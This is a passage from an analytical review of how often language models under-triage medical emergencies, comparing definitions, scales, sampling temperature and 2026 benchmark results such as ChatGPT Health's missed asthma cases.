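# Rare severe errors in language-model triage, and minimum-urgency rules against them

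## Triage levels and how a language model assigns them

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Nurses do it when patients arrive at an emergency department, and clinics do it for people who call or write. Language models, programs that generate text from patterns in their training data, now do part of this work. Occasionally a model assigns a low urgency to a serious case, and nobody looks at it soon. One protection is an escalation floor, a fixed rule outside the model that sets a minimum urgency for certain cases, whatever the model outputs.

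A triage decision is narrower than a diagnosis. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) describes its purpose as deciding who needs immediate evaluation, who can safely wait, and what level of care each person may need. The person making the decision often has only a brief complaint and a first set of vital signs, and must ask questions to learn the rest, such as when the symptoms began, whether they are getting worse, and what medicines the patient takes.

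### Two scales

According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). It has five levels, and level 1 is the most urgent. The nurse works through questions in a fixed order. A patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention gets level 1, and the questions stop there. A patient who is in a high-risk situation, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress gets level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the visit will take. Several means level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5. Two blood tests count as one resource because both are laboratory work, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. Finally, the nurse checks the vital signs of these less urgent patients and considers a more urgent level if they are abnormal.

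So the lower three levels mostly measure expected workload among patients who seem stable. Unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales, the ESI sets no waiting times. How long a patient whose urgency is underrated waits will depend on how crowded the department is. The handbook has one minimum-urgency rule, which gives a baby up to 28 days old with a temperature above 38 °C at least level 2.

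People at home need a different scale because they are deciding whether to seek care at all. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used four levels. Level A is for people who can stay at home and watch their symptoms, B for those who should have an appointment in the next few weeks, C for those who need a doctor within one or two days, and D for those who should go to an emergency department immediately. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adopted this scale for a benchmark of 914 cases and specified that the levels reflect equipment as well as time. C means that an outpatient clinic can treat the problem adequately, while D means that the patient needs something only an emergency department has at hand, such as monitoring or immediate treatment.

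Lower ESI numbers mean greater urgency, which can confuse readers comparing studies. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compares two chatbots with nurses and physicians, and defines over-triage as a lower ESI score than the physician's. Formulas are easier to follow if a higher number always means more urgent, so ESI level *e* becomes 6 − *e*, and the letters A to D become 1 to 4.

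### Under-triage and over-triage

Let *r* be the reference level, which counts as correct, and *m* the level the model assigns. Under-triage means *m* < *r*, and over-triage means *m* > *r*. Under-triage is severe when *r* − *m* is 2 or more. An emergency miss is a case whose reference level is the most urgent on the scale but to which the model assigns a lower one. Severe under-triage and emergency misses overlap, but an error can be one without being the other. For example, assigning C to a D case is an emergency miss that is only one level off, while assigning A to a C case is severe under-triage of a case that was not an emergency.

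All of this depends on *r*, which is a matter of judgment. Ramaswamy and colleagues had three physicians set the levels independently, with close agreement, but they allowed two adjacent levels as correct for half of their cases. Linzmayer and colleagues collected five emergency physicians' ratings for each of 667 cases and found the physicians too divided on 217 of them to justify a single answer. Studies that take the level from hospital records also inherit the errors of whoever recorded it. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which staff applied the ESI with 59% accuracy.

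Under-triage can delay treatment past the point where it would have saved a life. Over-triage mostly wastes money and time, though it can also harm other patients indirectly by taking staff attention, beds and monitors away from them. Trauma systems therefore tolerate more over-triage, and Gaber, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support for triage*, cite their goals as at most 5% under-triage and at most 35% over-triage. Over-triage is also the more common error in human practice. In a study of more than five million emergency visits that Zhu and colleagues cite, 32.2% of patients got the wrong ESI level but only 3.3% got one that was too low, which leaves about 29% with one that was too high.

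Caution helps only up to a point, though. If every message in a queue has level D, staff go back to reading them in order of arrival and no longer read the real emergency first.

### One message, from input to queue

Suppose a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes writes to his clinic in the evening. He is very thirsty, keeps having to urinate, feels sick and can manage sips of water. Ramaswamy and colleagues used these symptoms in a case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Their physicians assigned the case level D.

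The clinic's software first places the message inside a prompt, a block of fixed instructions. The prompt that Linzmayer and colleagues printed is typical. It contains definitions of the four levels and instructions to choose the single best one and to treat the case as a stranger's request for guidance, using only the information provided. It also sets the format of the answer as a line with the word "ACUITY", a colon and one letter.

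The model receives this text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the whole sequence to score every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next token. After "ACUITY:", nearly all the probability should be on the four letters. If the probabilities were 90% for D, 9% for C, 0.9% for B and 0.1% for A (invented figures), the draw would usually give D.

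Next, an ordinary program searches the output for the prescribed line and reads off the letter. This step, called parsing, can fail if the model has written something else, so the designer has to decide in advance what happens to a message without a valid level. The problem is larger when the model answers in free prose. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 respiratory questions to three chatbots in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. Each chatbot gave between two and six answers that never told the patient when or where to seek care.

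The letter then determines the message's place in the queue. A D might appear immediately on a nurse's screen, while a B joins a list that staff work through over the following days. The queue doesn't record the model's probabilities. If the model put 90% on D but the draw landed on B, the queue holds the same B as it would for someone asking about an old knee injury.

### Temperature, and why the level can change

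A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favors the most probable tokens. If *zᵢ* is the model's score for token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of that token is

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Dividing by a small *T* stretches the gaps between scores, and dividing by a large *T* shrinks them. Applied to the invented figures for the diabetic patient, the formula gives:

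| Temperature | D | C | B | A | B or A (severe under-triage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% | under 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 21.8% | 6.9% | 2.3% | 9.2% |

Every row has the same message and model. At temperature 1, one in a hundred runs (single executions of the model on one input) would produce a severe error.

Setting a triage system's temperature to 0 removes the random draw, because the software then always takes the most probable token, but this helps only when the most probable level is the right one. Suppose the correct level is D, but the model assigns 60% probability to C and 40% to D at temperature 1. The probability of choosing C rises to 69% at temperature 0.5 and to 100% at temperature 0.

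Treating the level as a single draw after "ACUITY:" is also a simplification. Many systems have the model write an explanation before the level, so every word of the explanation is a draw that shifts the probabilities of what follows. A model that has written "mild" is more likely to assign C. In the ketoacidosis case of Ramaswamy and colleagues, explanations that accompanied D included a warning that the condition can "progress quickly", while those that accompanied C included the remark that the patient was "not severely unstable now". (Those prompts also varied in the patient's race and in details such as a friend's reassurance, so chance may not be the only cause.) In a system that interviews the patient, the questions are draws too, and an unlucky one can leave the decisive symptom unmentioned.

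It is hard to tell how often this matters in practice. Xiao and colleagues submitted each of their questions twice, about ten days apart. In 1.3% to 5.3% of the pairs, depending on the chatbot, the two answers differed by at least two levels, or one recommended emergency assessment and the other home or routine care. They were right not to attribute the differences to sampling alone, because they used public web pages, where they couldn't see the temperature or whether the company had changed the model in between.

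Benchmarks can hide this variation. Linzmayer and colleagues ran every model five times per case at temperature 1 and scored the most frequent level, with ties going to the more urgent one. If each run independently has a 90% chance of D, this procedure returns D more than 99% of the time, but a patient who gets a single run has a 10% chance of a lower level.

### Three uses

The effect of a wrong level depends on who checks the model's answer before the patient acts on it. When a model advises the public, nobody does, and the patient decides alone whether to go to hospital. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health as a consumer tool in January 2026, and Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that it is free, always available and open to people with emergencies, whatever its designers intended. Such tools usually answer in prose without a triage letter, and readers can infer a lower urgency from that prose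 than the same model would assign if asked for a level. Linzmayer and colleagues compared the two formats on the same cases and found that the conversational answer was less urgent in 91% of disagreements. Conversational answers often opened with a mild suggestion, such as contacting a doctor, and listed the reasons for going to an emergency department only further down.

A model that supports a triage nurse works under better conditions, because the patient is in the building, someone has measured the pulse and blood pressure, and the nurse can overrule the suggestion. Gaber and colleagues tested models for this role as a "first-pass aid" on 2,000 real emergency cases with ESI levels. They ran each case once with only what a patient could report and once with vital signs added, which modestly increased exact matches. The models were from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, now several generations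 old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. Their second scoring method is still of interest because it treats under-triage as worse than over-triage. It accepted a level one step too urgent as correct but never one that was not urgent enough.

Automatic sorting of messages falls between these two, because clinicians will read the message eventually but the model decides when. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) justifies automating the task on the grounds that the messages patients send through a clinic's web portal are short, informal and full of errors, and a busy practice cannot read each one in time. Unlike the nurse, the model has only the text and perhaps the patient's medical record.

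Models can sort messages without sampling text. In the same work, a small classifier trained on synthetic messages output an urgency category directly, and it did far better on a synthetic test than a general model working from a prompt. A classifier that always returns its highest-scoring category does not sample, so if it misclassifies a message, it will normally make the same error each time. In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) have models judge which of two messages is more urgent instead of assigning levels. This gives an order in which to read the messages, but it does not establish whether any given message is an emergency.

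### An invented service

In an invented example with round numbers, a service receives 10,000 contacts, and a language model assigns each one a level from A to D. The correct level is D for 200 of the contacts. The model assigns D to 190 of these and a lower level to the other 10.

Those 10 missed emergencies are 5% of the emergencies and 0.1% of all contacts. Both figures are correct, but they leave very different impressions. Overall accuracy is even less informative, because a model that never output D would miss all 200 emergencies and still be right 98% of the time about whether a contact was an emergency.

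The 10 are also hard to find afterwards. If the model gave D to none of the other 9,800 contacts, the 10 are among 9,810 with a lower level, or about one in 980.

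## Severe under-triage: definitions and measured rates

In the invented service, 10 of the 200 emergencies got a level below D. The count would be the same whether all 10 got a C, meaning a doctor within two days, or an A, meaning no doctor at all. Researchers disagree about whether to separate these outcomes. On one benchmark, a model's score for the same answers is either 100% or 23%, depending on this choice.

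### Four definitions

The simplest definition of severe under-triage, introduced in the previous section, is a gap of two or more levels. It works on any scale with at least three levels and doesn't require deciding which levels are dangerous. A narrower definition for the ESI counts only patients who belong in level 1 or 2 but are assigned level 4 or 5. These patients need lifesaving treatment or are at high risk, but the model has placed them among patients who should need at most one resource.

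An emergency miss, by contrast, counts even if the gap is only one level.

The remaining approach sets a minimum acceptable action for each case and counts the answers that fall below it. Ramaswamy and colleagues call this minimum the "acceptable clinical floor". It is the correct level when a case has only one, and the lower level when their physicians accepted two adjacent levels. For a case marked C/D, an answer of B is therefore below the floor, but an answer of C is not. This floor is used only to score answers afterwards, whereas an escalation floor changes the level before anyone acts on it.

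The table below applies all four definitions to some possible errors on the ESI, in its own numbering (1 is the most urgent). The last column assumes that every patient who belongs in level 1 or 2 must be assigned level 1 or 2.

| Correct level → assigned level | Gap of two levels | Level 4–5 for a true 1–2 | Emergency miss | Below the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | no | no | yes | no |
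| 1 → 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 2 → 3 | no | no | no | yes |
| 2 → 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 → 5 | yes | no | no | no |

No two columns match. The error from level 2 to level 3 is perhaps the most worrying, because it moves a high-risk patient into a large group of people who seem stable, but only the definition based on a stated minimum counts it as severe. The definition based on a two-level gap counts an error from level 3 to level 5 as severe, even if the model's only mistake was expecting no tests when the patient needed two.

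The delay caused by a one-level drop also varies between scales. On the A to D scale, a drop from D to C replaces immediate care with a wait of up to two days. On the three-level scale of the Nigerian benchmark below, a one-level drop replaces referral within an hour with referral later that day.

### IyawoBench: 100% or 23%

*IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 synthetic fever cases generated from statistics on 1,200 visits to 19 primary health centres in Oyo State, Nigeria. The illnesses range from uncomplicated malaria to bacterial meningitis. For each case, the model chooses whether to treat the patient at the centre, refer them today, or refer them immediately. Immediate referral is the correct choice in half of the cases.

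Their "safety score" was the share of those 100 emergencies that the model did not assign to treatment at the centre. All six models scored 100%, including Qwen 3 32B and GPT OSS 20B, which had given almost no usable answers. These two wrote paragraphs of clinical reasoning in which the software could not find a level, and they got two and one of the 200 cases right, respectively. The formula counted an answer without a level as safe because it did not assign the patient to treatment at the centre.

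Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026), in *IyawoBench v2.0*, went back to the same cases with three models at temperature 0 and added a stricter measure. If the levels are numbered 1 to 3, with 3 the most urgent, the two measures are:

lenient sensitivity = share of cases with *r* = 3 for which *m* ≠ 1

strict sensitivity = share of cases with *r* = 3 for which *m* = 3

A case fails the lenient measure only if the answer is unreadable or the gap is two levels. The lenient measure therefore tracks severe under-triage among emergencies, while the strict one tracks emergency misses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% on both. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 100% on the lenient measure but 23% on the strict one, because it assigned 77 of the 100 emergencies to referral today.

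The published error rates also imply that Llama 3.1 8B moved 29 of the 60 cases that belonged at referral today down to treatment at the centre, and none up. That brings its total to 106 under-triage errors in 200 cases, none of them severe. A definition based on two levels does not catch a model that places nearly every case one level too low.

It is hard to see how an error of one level could be harmless here, because Gabriel and colleagues cite death rates above 20% for bacterial meningitis and severe sepsis without prompt hospital treatment. The second paper assigns a penalty to each error. In its main scenario, the penalty is 8 points for an emergency triaged one level too low and 20 points for one triaged two levels too low. Weights like these avoid the all-or-nothing choice between definitions, though someone still has to choose the weights.

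The benchmark calls for some caution because a single author set the reference levels without a panel of physicians, and he also founded the clinical platform whose records supplied the statistics. The two papers give different dates for those records. The second paper's summary table also lists Llama 3.3 70B as having a "systematic downgrade bias", but the model caught all 100 emergencies, which rules out such a bias under the paper's own definition. The counts are still consistent with each other and are enough to show how much two definitions can differ. They do not show how a typical system would behave, because Llama 3.1 8B is a small, old model.

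### ChatGPT Health: 33 of 64

The best-known rate in this field comes from a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged about 52% of emergencies. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. They then produced 16 variants of each of the 60 vignettes by varying the patient's race and gender, whether a remark played down the symptoms, and whether there was an obstacle to getting care. They entered the resulting 960 prompts in new conversations between January 9 and 11, 2026.

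Only four of the 60 vignettes had D as the single correct answer, and those four cover two scenarios. Each had 16 variants, which gives 64 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues confirm in their supplement that the 51.6% is 33 of those 64.

| Scenario | Version | Assigned a level below D |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | with measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | with measurements | 5 of 16 |
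| Diabetic ketoacidosis | symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, the oxygen level is low, the breathing test result is far below the patient's best, and carbon dioxide is building up in the blood, which together point to approaching respiratory failure. In its explanations, ChatGPT Health often mentioned that the patient could still speak in full sentences and was not straining the neck muscles to breathe, and it treated the absence of these late signs as reassuring.

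All 33 misses received a C, so none was severe under the two-level definition. The rest of the test contains hardly any severe errors either. The 480 responses to cases with one correct level included 10 other under-triage errors. Eight were on B cases, which can only drop one level, to A, and two were on C cases, so at most two of the 43 errors in this group spanned two levels. Of the 480 responses to cases with two acceptable levels, three fell below the acceptable clinical floor.

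After peer reviewers noted how few emergencies the study included, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook emergencies on January 27: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health assigned D in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 responses would lower the miss rate from 51.6% to 17.2%. Both percentages depend on which scenarios the researchers chose, so neither is a rate for emergencies in general. The results support only the narrower finding that ChatGPT Health recognized emergencies with classic signs and often under-triaged an asthma attack that was still getting worse.

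The 16 variants don't help much with this problem. None of the four changes had a statistically significant effect on under-triage in the cases with one correct level, so testing 16 versions of one asthma attack is much more like testing one patient 16 times than testing 16 patients. One reviewer made this point about the whole test and objected to describing it as 960 separate trials.

The measured rate also depends heavily on which scenarios the physicians classed as emergencies. Twelve of the 30 scenarios had C/D as the reference, including appendicitis, a blood clot in the leg and bleeding from the stomach. Either answer counted as correct, and only two of ChatGPT Health's 384 responses to these scenarios fell below C. If the physicians had required D for some of them, the study would have counted many more emergencies, and the rate might have been very different.

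### OpenEvidence on the same cases

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that looks up medical sources before it answers. It gave a triage level for all 64 emergency prompts and under-triaged eight of them (12.5%). It declined to give a level in 65 of the 960 responses, all for less urgent cases described by symptoms alone.

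All eight were in the versions without measurements, where the rate was 25%, compared with zero in the versions with measurements. ChatGPT Health's five ketoacidosis misses, by contrast, were all in the version with laboratory results. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that a few normal values led it to judge the case less urgent. With so few vignettes, the contrast may not mean much.

OpenEvidence had the lower miss rate, but it over-triaged 68.0% of the cases that could stay at home, compared with 64.8% for ChatGPT Health. Jia and colleagues treat refusals as a separate outcome. This is better than counting them as safe, as the IyàwóBench safety score does, because a refusal is only safe if somebody then looks at the case.

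### Fifteen chatbots and 23 missed psychiatric emergencies

Two scenarios are too few to estimate a general rate. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, used 28 different psychiatric emergencies. They chose a combination of a condition and a risk for each, such as psychosis in someone who is vulnerable to exploitation, and had GPT-5.4 write each combination at four levels of urgency. A consultant psychiatrist checked the 112 vignettes. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned them into messages from the patient or someone close to them, with instructions to include every fact needed for the decision. The typical message was more than 500 words long.

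The scale resembles the one for ChatGPT Health. A means self-care or routine follow-up, B means assessment within a week, C within 24 to 48 hours, and D immediately. In March 2026 the researchers tested 15 models on the vignettes, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a temperature of 0.2. Each model got its own newly written message for each vignette.

The models missed the emergency in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%). Another five emergency trials produced no usable answer, and counting them as misses would raise the rate to 6.7%. The uncertainty is wider than it would be for 415 independent trials, because the trials reuse 28 vignettes and 15 models.

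The reference levels came from the design of the vignettes, so Weilnhammer and colleagues also asked 50 clinicians to rate the cases. On the vignettes that at least 75% of the raters considered emergencies, the models missed 35 of 430, or 8.1%. Two clinicians who rated the same vignette chose the same level 63.1% of the time, and they agreed least on the intermediate levels.

All 23 misses received a C, so none was a severe error under the two-level definition. Llama 3.1 8B also made no severe errors on the fever cases, but its result is less reassuring because it caught 23% of emergencies, while the fifteen chatbots caught more than 94%.

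Of the 786 wrong levels, 763 (97.1%) were too urgent. The other 23 were the missed emergencies, so no model under-triaged a B or C case. About 5% of all errors spanned two or more levels, and all of these were over-triage. Models that missed fewer emergencies also tended to over-triage more, which suggests that they differ mainly in their threshold for urgency.

The explanations for the 23 misses resemble those for the asthma attack: in both tests, the models identified the danger but did not assign the top level because a textbook sign was missing. In the 23 misses, the models often described the person as deteriorating badly or no longer able to protect themselves, then justified C by the absence of active suicidal intent or current violence.

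The models' stated confidence was not a useful warning of errors. They rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of the available ratings and in all 23 misses, so a rule that sent only low-confidence answers to a clinician would have caught none of the misses. ChatGPT Health gave its confidence as a percentage, which averaged 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong. When Ramaswamy and colleagues compared answers within the same vignette, they found no significant relationship between confidence and accuracy.

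The answers were also very stable. Weilnhammer and colleagues sent the original messages to the available models two more times and calculated an intraclass correlation of 0.971 across the three calls. This measure compares variation between cases with variation between repeated answers to the same case, and it would equal 1 if the repeated answers never differed. With answers this stable, the misses are unlikely to be mostly due to chance. But the correlation was calculated across all four levels at a low temperature, and it does not show how many of the 23 misses would recur.

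Newer models were not consistently safer. The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of four families. The share of emergencies caught rose by 7.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and by 4.2 for Grok, stayed the same for GPT-5, and fell by 3.6 for Gemini Pro. Each model was tested on only 28 emergencies, so a change of 3.6 points corresponds to a single vignette.

### Real patients and the human baseline

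All these rates come from invented patients, while the usual human baseline is the 3.3% under-triage rate that Sax and colleagues found in more than five million real emergency visits. The two are not directly comparable, so the 5.5% rate in the psychiatric test does not show that the models do slightly worse than nurses.

The 3.3% and 5.5% rates are not comparable because the first is a share of all visits, including the many that were not urgent, and the second is a share of emergencies. In the invented service, the same 10 misses were 0.1% of contacts and 5% of emergencies.

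As a share of all cases, the 15 psychiatric chatbots under-triaged 23 of 1,674 (1.4%), ChatGPT Health under-triaged 43 of the 480 with one correct level (9.0%), and Llama 3.1 8B under-triaged 106 of 200 (53%). These rates are not comparable with the nurses' 3.3%, because a quarter of the psychiatric cases and half of the fever cases were emergencies by design, and because a nurse can see and examine the patient. Showing that models under-triage more or less often than nurses would require measuring both on the same patients with the same definition.

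AcuityBench comes closer to real use, because 362 of its 914 cases are messages that people posted on a medical advice forum. Linzmayer and colleagues report results on 527 cases with one clear urgency level, which include forum messages along with vignettes and conversations from other sources. When the models had to answer by choosing a letter, under-triage ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 27.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B, again as a share of all cases. Most under-triage and over-triage errors were off by one level.

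Reports from deployed systems often measure something other than under-triage. Gabriel and colleagues cite an evaluation of a language-model tool in 16 Kenyan primary care facilities, where 7.8% of its recommendations were actively harmful. Those recommendations concerned how to manage patients, so the rate is not an estimate of under-triage, but it is a reminder that benchmark scores that look safe do not measure harm in a clinic.

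Miss rates such as 51.6% can't be converted into numbers of patients for consumer chatbots, because there is no figure for how many users have an emergency. According to Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026), OpenAI says more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues had no data on how people use ChatGPT Health, and one of their reviewers argued that people in real emergencies would call for help instead.

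### Did multiple choice create the failures?

The prompt in the ChatGPT Health test required the model to answer with one letter, use only the information in the message, and answer even if it would normally ask a question first. People don't usually talk to a chatbot this way. A reviewer suggested letting the model answer freely and converting its answers to triage levels afterwards. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the letters because they make scoring reproducible. They listed the format as a limitation and did not test other wordings.

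Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They wrote their own asthma case and ran it 25 times per model in each format. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 got every run right in both formats. The letter format clearly caused the failure for some models in this one case.

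An earlier version of their work concluded that natural conversation rescues triage. They withdrew that conclusion after a larger experiment with the 60 original vignettes. Six models answered each vignette in four formats, which combined two ways of writing the case with two ways of answering. Two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also served as judges and converted the free-text answers into letters. On the four emergency vignettes, the results were:

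| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One letter only | 20.8% |

Here free text made matters worse, whichever wording the models read. The letters did not create these misses. If anything, they prevented some.

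The free-text answers rarely just told the patient to wait, so it is too early to conclude that chatbots are more dangerous in conversation. In the vignette of ketoacidosis without measurements, they typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones now, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the values were high or they couldn't check. The A to D scale has no letter for "today", because C means 24 to 48 hours and D means now. The two judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, and every free-text miss was an answer of this kind that a judge scored as C. One judge counted five of the six free-text answers to that vignette's original wording as misses, and the other counted only one of the same six.

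The seriousness of such an answer depends on what the patient does next. Someone who has a meter and uses it will soon find out that they need the hospital, but someone who reads the first line and goes to bed will not. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found conditional advice of this sort in about 60% of free-text answers, and they rightly point out that a single-message test treats the first answer as the end of the conversation. A physician on their team rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, but they do not offer this small sample as proof of safety.

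In the benchmark of Linzmayer and colleagues, all 12 models also under-triaged more often in free-text conversation than in forced choice. The rate rose from 7.1% in forced choice to 25.6% in conversation for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 2.5% to 16.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge model agreed with human raters about as often as the human raters agreed with each other, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

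Weilnhammer and colleagues got a different result when they removed the letters. Their models missed 3.8% of psychiatric emergencies, slightly fewer than the 5.5% in the main test. The free-text prompt asked for one sentence that included the timing of any medical assessment, so the models had less room for conditional plans. That may be why removing the letters didn't raise the miss rate, though no one has tested this explanation.

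The effect of free text can change direction even within a family of smaller open models. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) found that free text improved accuracy by 16.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 4B and reduced it by 10 points for Gemma 3 12B when the cases were in a patient's words. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to detect from the models' internal activity whether a case might need emergency care. The classifiers were almost perfect in both formats while the model was reading the case, but less accurate just before it chose a letter. The models' internal activity therefore seems to contain information about urgency, some of which is lost before the answer. When a case's triage level changed between formats, it usually moved by one level.

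Anyone raising this objection must also explain why some failures persist when the model is changed. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 variants of the original prompts for ketoacidosis without measurements, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 9. In their larger experiment, most runs under every format rated the asthma case without measurements below D. Their physician doubted that D was the only defensible answer for a patient who can speak in full sentences. If the physician is right, the dispute is about the reference level. That doubt is more persuasive for the version without measurements than for the one with rising carbon dioxide. If the asthma version without measurements is excluded, ChatGPT Health still missed 18 of the remaining 48.

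On balance, the objection rules out using 51.6% as a general miss rate, but it does not establish that the multiple-choice format caused the misses. The format matters most at the boundary between C and D, where nearly all the missed emergencies lie. There is little evidence that the format moves cases by two levels.

### The rates side by side

The table gives the testing date if the researchers published it, and otherwise the publication date. "Any lower level" means an emergency miss.

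| Source | Model | Date | Type of case | What counts as a miss | Misses | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriel and Olawuyi | Llama 3.1 8B | July 2026 | Synthetic fever cases | Two levels too low | 0 | 100 emergencies |
| Gabriel and Olawuyi | Llama 3.1 8B | July 2026 | Synthetic fever cases | Any lower level | 77 | 100 emergencies |
| Gabriel and Olawuyi | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | July 2026 | Synthetic fever cases | Any lower level | 0 | 100 emergencies |
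| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | January 2026 | Asthma attack and ketoacidosis | Any lower level | 33 | 64 responses |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | January 2026 | Four textbook emergencies | Any lower level | 0 | 128 responses |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | January 2026 | Cases with two acceptable levels | Below the lower acceptable level | 3 | 480 responses |
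| Jia and colleagues | OpenEvidence | 2026 | Asthma attack and ketoacidosis | Any lower level | 8 | 64 responses |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Six models, original prompt | 2026 | Asthma attack and ketoacidosis | Any lower level | 8 | 48 responses |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Six models, patient's words and free text | 2026 | Asthma attack and ketoacidosis | Any lower level, according to two judges | 48 | 96 judgments on 48 responses |
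| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 chatbots | March 2026 | Psychiatric emergencies | Any lower level | 23 | 415 trials |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 chatbots | March 2026 | Psychiatric emergencies | Two levels too low | 0 | 415 trials |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 chatbots | March 2026 | Emergencies according to at least 75% of clinicians | Any lower level | 35 | 430 trials |
| Linzmayer and colleagues | 12 models, forced letter | 2026 | Forum messages, conversations and vignettes | Under-triage at any level | 2.5% to 27.7% | 527 cases per model |
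| Linzmayer and colleagues | 12 models, conversation | 2026 | Forum messages, conversations and vignettes | Under-triage at any level | 14.0% to 35.7% | 527 cases per model |

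## Random and consistent errors across repeated runs

Most of the miss rates in the previous section come from tests that ran each case once, so they do not show whether the model would miss the same emergency again. If it usually would not, a clinic could catch most such errors simply by running each case three times, but this would not help if the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

### Two systems that miss 1% of emergencies

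Let *pᵢ* be the probability that a model misses emergency *i* in a single run, with the message, the model and its settings all fixed. The expected miss rate in a test with *N* emergencies is the average of these probabilities:

miss rate = (*p₁* + *p₂* + … + *p_N*) / *N*

Two systems can each miss 1% of emergencies on average but have very different patterns of error. System A misses the same 1% on every run, so *pᵢ*, the probability of missing emergency *i*, is 1 for those emergencies and 0 for the others. System B has *pᵢ* = 0.01 for every emergency. A test with one run per case cannot distinguish the two systems.

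System A makes consistent errors, which appear in all or nearly all runs on an input, while System B makes sporadic errors, which appear in only some runs.

Suppose the software now runs the model three times, independently, and goes with the majority. It misses an emergency if at least two of the three runs miss it, which has probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If the software instead takes the most urgent of the three levels, it misses an emergency only if all three runs miss it, which has probability *p*³.

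| | One run | Majority of three | Most urgent of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| System B | 1% | 0.03% | 0.0001% (one in a million) |
| A single case with *p* = 0.7 | 70% | 78.4% | 34.3% |

As the last row shows, majority voting makes a miss more likely when the model already misses more than half the time. Real models can miss this often. In the letter format of the asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran 25 times, GPT-5.2 missed the emergency in 84% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 76%. If these frequencies are close to the true probabilities, a majority vote of three would raise the miss rates to 93% and 85%. Taking the most urgent of three answers would lower them to 59% and 44%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro would still miss every time.

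Taking the most urgent level from repeated runs can never add a miss, but it does add false alarms. In the invented service, 9,800 contacts were not emergencies. If each had a 1% chance of a D on each run, a single run would send 98 to the top of the queue, and taking the most urgent level from three runs would send about 291.

A tester can tell System A from System B with just two runs per case, if each result stays linked to its case. The share of emergencies missed in the first run that the model misses again in the second is the average of *pᵢ*² divided by the average of *pᵢ*, which is 100% for System A and 1% for System B.

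If System A's misses have something in common, such as asthma in a patient who can still speak, an escalation floor could catch them all with one rule for that group. System B's misses can occur in any emergency, so its floor would have to cover every kind.

### Why repeated answers differ

The most familiar source of variation is random token sampling, which affects both the level and any written explanation. So *pᵢ* depends on the model, the prompt and the answer format.

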